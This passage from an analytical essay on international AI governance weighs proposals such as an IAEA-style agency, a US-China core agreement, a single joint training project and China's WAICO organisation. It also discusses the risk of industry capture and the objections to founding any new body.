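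Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a single agency that would set safety standards, inspect data centres and promote access to AI. Countries in a linked agreement would sell the newest chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. The agency would examine companies and sites directly, unlike a body that certifies countries, though Belfield sees the two approaches as ends of a spectrum.

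Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency would be easier to set up, but it would leave out one of the two countries whose restraint matters most. Belfield replies that the chip controls already shut China out, and that the agreement would at least give China a way to get them relaxed.

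The comparison with the IAEA has another weakness. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that only states without nuclear weapons must accept full IAEA inspections. In AI, the United States and China are in the position of the nuclear-armed states, so the IAEA's record is little evidence of whether they would admit inspectors.

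The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that a "regime complex" will govern AI, meaning a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. Climate policy works this way, with separate bodies for science, treaties and money. Countries could make progress on several problems at once, give each body different members and start without a treaty.

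The prediction has held up well. By late 2026 there was a UN scientific panel, a network of testing institutes, a planned US-China channel and the September Call. The paper's warnings about gaps and duplication have also held up, since none of these bodies can inspect a data centre. The paper also warns of forum shopping, in which a country uses whichever institution suits it best. For example, a developer's home government could report minor incidents to a friendly network and leave serious ones unreported. A common incident form and a rule about which body receives it first would help.

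**A US-China core.** Two governments can agree quickly if they leave out the issues that are hardest to settle. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They could do so because they had dropped underground tests from the negotiations. Years of talks on those had stalled over inspections. More than a hundred countries had signed the treaty by October, though France and China refused.

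A small core could also agree to keep the most dangerous AI from spreading and set rules for how its own members use it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager consider this the only multilateral arrangement with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies, and it needs less inspection of the leaders. They think it would work best if the danger levelled off once the leaders had the technology, as it partly did when both superpowers had enough warheads to retaliate. If each new model gives its owner a further reason to take risks, even a race between two leaders may be too dangerous.

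The core would then have to persuade others to accept rules they hadn't written. Countries that host data centres would probably ask for access or chips in return, just as states without nuclear weapons asked for civilian nuclear technology in the 1960s.

**A joint project or monopoly.** In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, prepared for the American government, concluded that inspections alone could not stop a nuclear arms race. It proposed that an international authority own the dangerous parts of the industry, including the uranium mines. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan based on it.

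Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager think governments should reconsider the idea of letting only one international project train the most capable AI models. Inspectors then wouldn't have to work out whether a rival's training run is permitted. They would mainly have to make sure that nobody else has enough chips to train such a model. The project could also get so far ahead that others would stop trying to catch up.

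The project may reduce the need for inspections less than it seems to. Large data centres also serve customers, so unless the project ran those data centres too, inspectors would still need to check what the chips were being used for. Hidden chips would be as hard to find as before. The project would also concentrate enormous power, and one state or a small group might take control of it. As a safeguard, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager suggest that large training runs could require a digital key from each major power, or that the data centres could be built where any major power could destroy them.

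Belfield favours a narrower project, led by the United States with its allies and companies, that would begin with a pilot and absorb other frontier projects later. Agreements with adversaries would come last, and the early stages would look to China much like one side of a race.

### China's proposals

China has already founded an international AI organisation, though it does not limit training. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African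 and 12 Asian countries. The Business Times' *Waico* reports that no member of the G7 or the European Union signed.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO is limited to civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, training experts, aligning standards and encouraging open-source development. The agreement also refers to addressing AI's risks together, but the listed functions include no inspections, training limits or incident registry. WAICO would therefore do part of the information job and some benefit sharing, and leave compliance to others.

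Any country can apply to join. A council of all members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Two thirds of the members must be present. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes, less than half the membership, could carry a decision. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, and if the organisation started with three members, two could meet and decide for all of them.

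The number of signatories has since grown to 38. China was the first to ratify, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), dated 9 November. On 18 November the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that Russia's prime minister had signed a decree accepting the agreement. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but Russia's decree took effect the same day. It is unclear whether a third country has ratified, so WAICO may not yet legally exist.

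The two camps overlap, although WAICO has no Western members. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have signed both the WAICO agreement and the September Call. The UN secretary-general attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that in November China's ambassador in Washington urged the United States to join. The American government seems unlikely to accept while it promotes Pax Silica, its own initiative to keep AI and chip supply chains secure from China.

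*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a more ambitious plan from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, puts the UN at the centre. Reviewers would regularly and publicly assess whether countries had kept their promises, and arbitrators could issue binding rulings on disputes. Experts would handle routine risks, and national leaders would handle the gravest. Countries with less capacity would have lighter duties. The plan is not official Chinese policy, and experts from other countries contributed, but it shows that international compliance reviews have support among Chinese institutions.

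The same plan criticises bilateral deals and "small cliques" for weakening common rules. The Chinese government has been more flexible, pursuing WAICO, a larger role for the UN and direct talks with Washington simultaneously.

### Keeping companies from running the body

Companies helped put the idea of an international agency on the agenda. The Carnegie paper recounts that in spring 2023 OpenAI's founders called for an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence. Three of the eleven people who wrote the survey by Ho and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and another was an OpenAI contractor. Their affiliations show how much of the expertise is inside the industry, though they don't discredit the ideas. Companies also hold much of the data. Belfield thinks a basic register of advanced chips could start with reports from only six companies.

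Established developers would gain from rules that mainly burden newcomers. Suppose an audit costs $20 million a year whatever the company's size. That is 0.04 percent of revenue for a developer with $50 billion a year, and 20 percent for a start-up with $100 million. Exempting developers below a size threshold solves most of this problem, but the largest companies would have a reason to argue for a low threshold.

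Companies may also resist rules that burden them. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons, because it feared for its trade secrets. Belfield cites this as a reason to inspect only the largest data centres and perhaps some randomly chosen chips.

Even a body in which only governments vote can end up close to the industry it regulates. In 2017 the research group InfluenceMap found that 31 percent of countries at a recent environmental meeting of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, were represented partly by people from business. An AI body could require delegates to disclose their employers, and bar its inspectors from working for a developer for a year or two after they leave. It could let companies comment on draft standards as long as it published their comments.

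An international body also needs rules about its funding. WAICO may accept contributions from companies, but Magliveras notes that its council must approve them and that they must not distort its purposes. A fixed levy on every large developer would be safer than donations, because no company could threaten to withdraw it.

The most important safeguard is probably for the body to employ its own testers and have its own computers. Otherwise it would have to ask developers which tests are meaningful and what the results imply. It couldn't match the leading companies' salaries, so it would partly depend on staff lent by governments and universities, and on people who preferred the work despite the lower pay.

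### The case against any new body

The main political objection is sovereignty, and it is strongest for the countries that matter most. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. Major powers did give up biological weapons, but the treaty had no inspections and the leading powers already had nuclear weapons. Supporters can reply that joining is voluntary, that members can leave (WAICO requires a year's notice), and that countries without developers would gain some say over risks they already bear. This is a good answer for Kenya or Norway. For the United States and China, the best reply is that each would get limits on the other in return, but no precedent shows that this would be enough.

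Another objection is that such a body would take too long to set up, but the delay depends on how much it requires of its members. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, it began work in 1957, and its model agreement for thorough inspections dates from the early 1970s. That is far too slow for AI at its present pace. WAICO, by contrast, went from proposal to signing in a year because it requires little, and the 1963 test ban took days to negotiate because the negotiators left out inspections. Governments could found a registry quickly and add inspections later, although Belfield expects the full system to take years or decades.

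Other critics would rather adapt existing agencies. Maas and Villalobos describe proposals to extend the work of the International Telecommunication Union, the ICAO and other UN agencies, and note that governments increasingly prefer this to founding new organisations. This approach makes sense for AI in cockpits or on ships, where the agencies know the industry and have members worldwide. But no UN agency has the staff to test frontier models or the right to enter a data centre. Governments would have to negotiate those powers either way, and giving an existing agency a new mandate can be as contentious as creating a new one. The Carnegie paper cites the increasingly bitter elections for the telecommunication union's leadership.

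National regulation can reach well beyond a country's borders. A company that wants to sell in Europe may apply European rules everywhere, and American export controls already affect chip buyers around the world. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager think national standards work fairly well for AI products but less well for development, because a country can gain by cutting corners and such laws often exempt national security work. An international body wouldn't necessarily cover that work either. WAICO and the UN panel both exclude military AI from their mandates.

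Talks between the United States and China may be the quickest way to limit frontier training, and a new organisation could distract the few officials who understand the subject. The two governments can exchange warnings or agree on a threshold without a secretariat. But they would need outside help once a developer could move its next training run to a third country, or once each accused the other of cheating and no outsider had seen the evidence.
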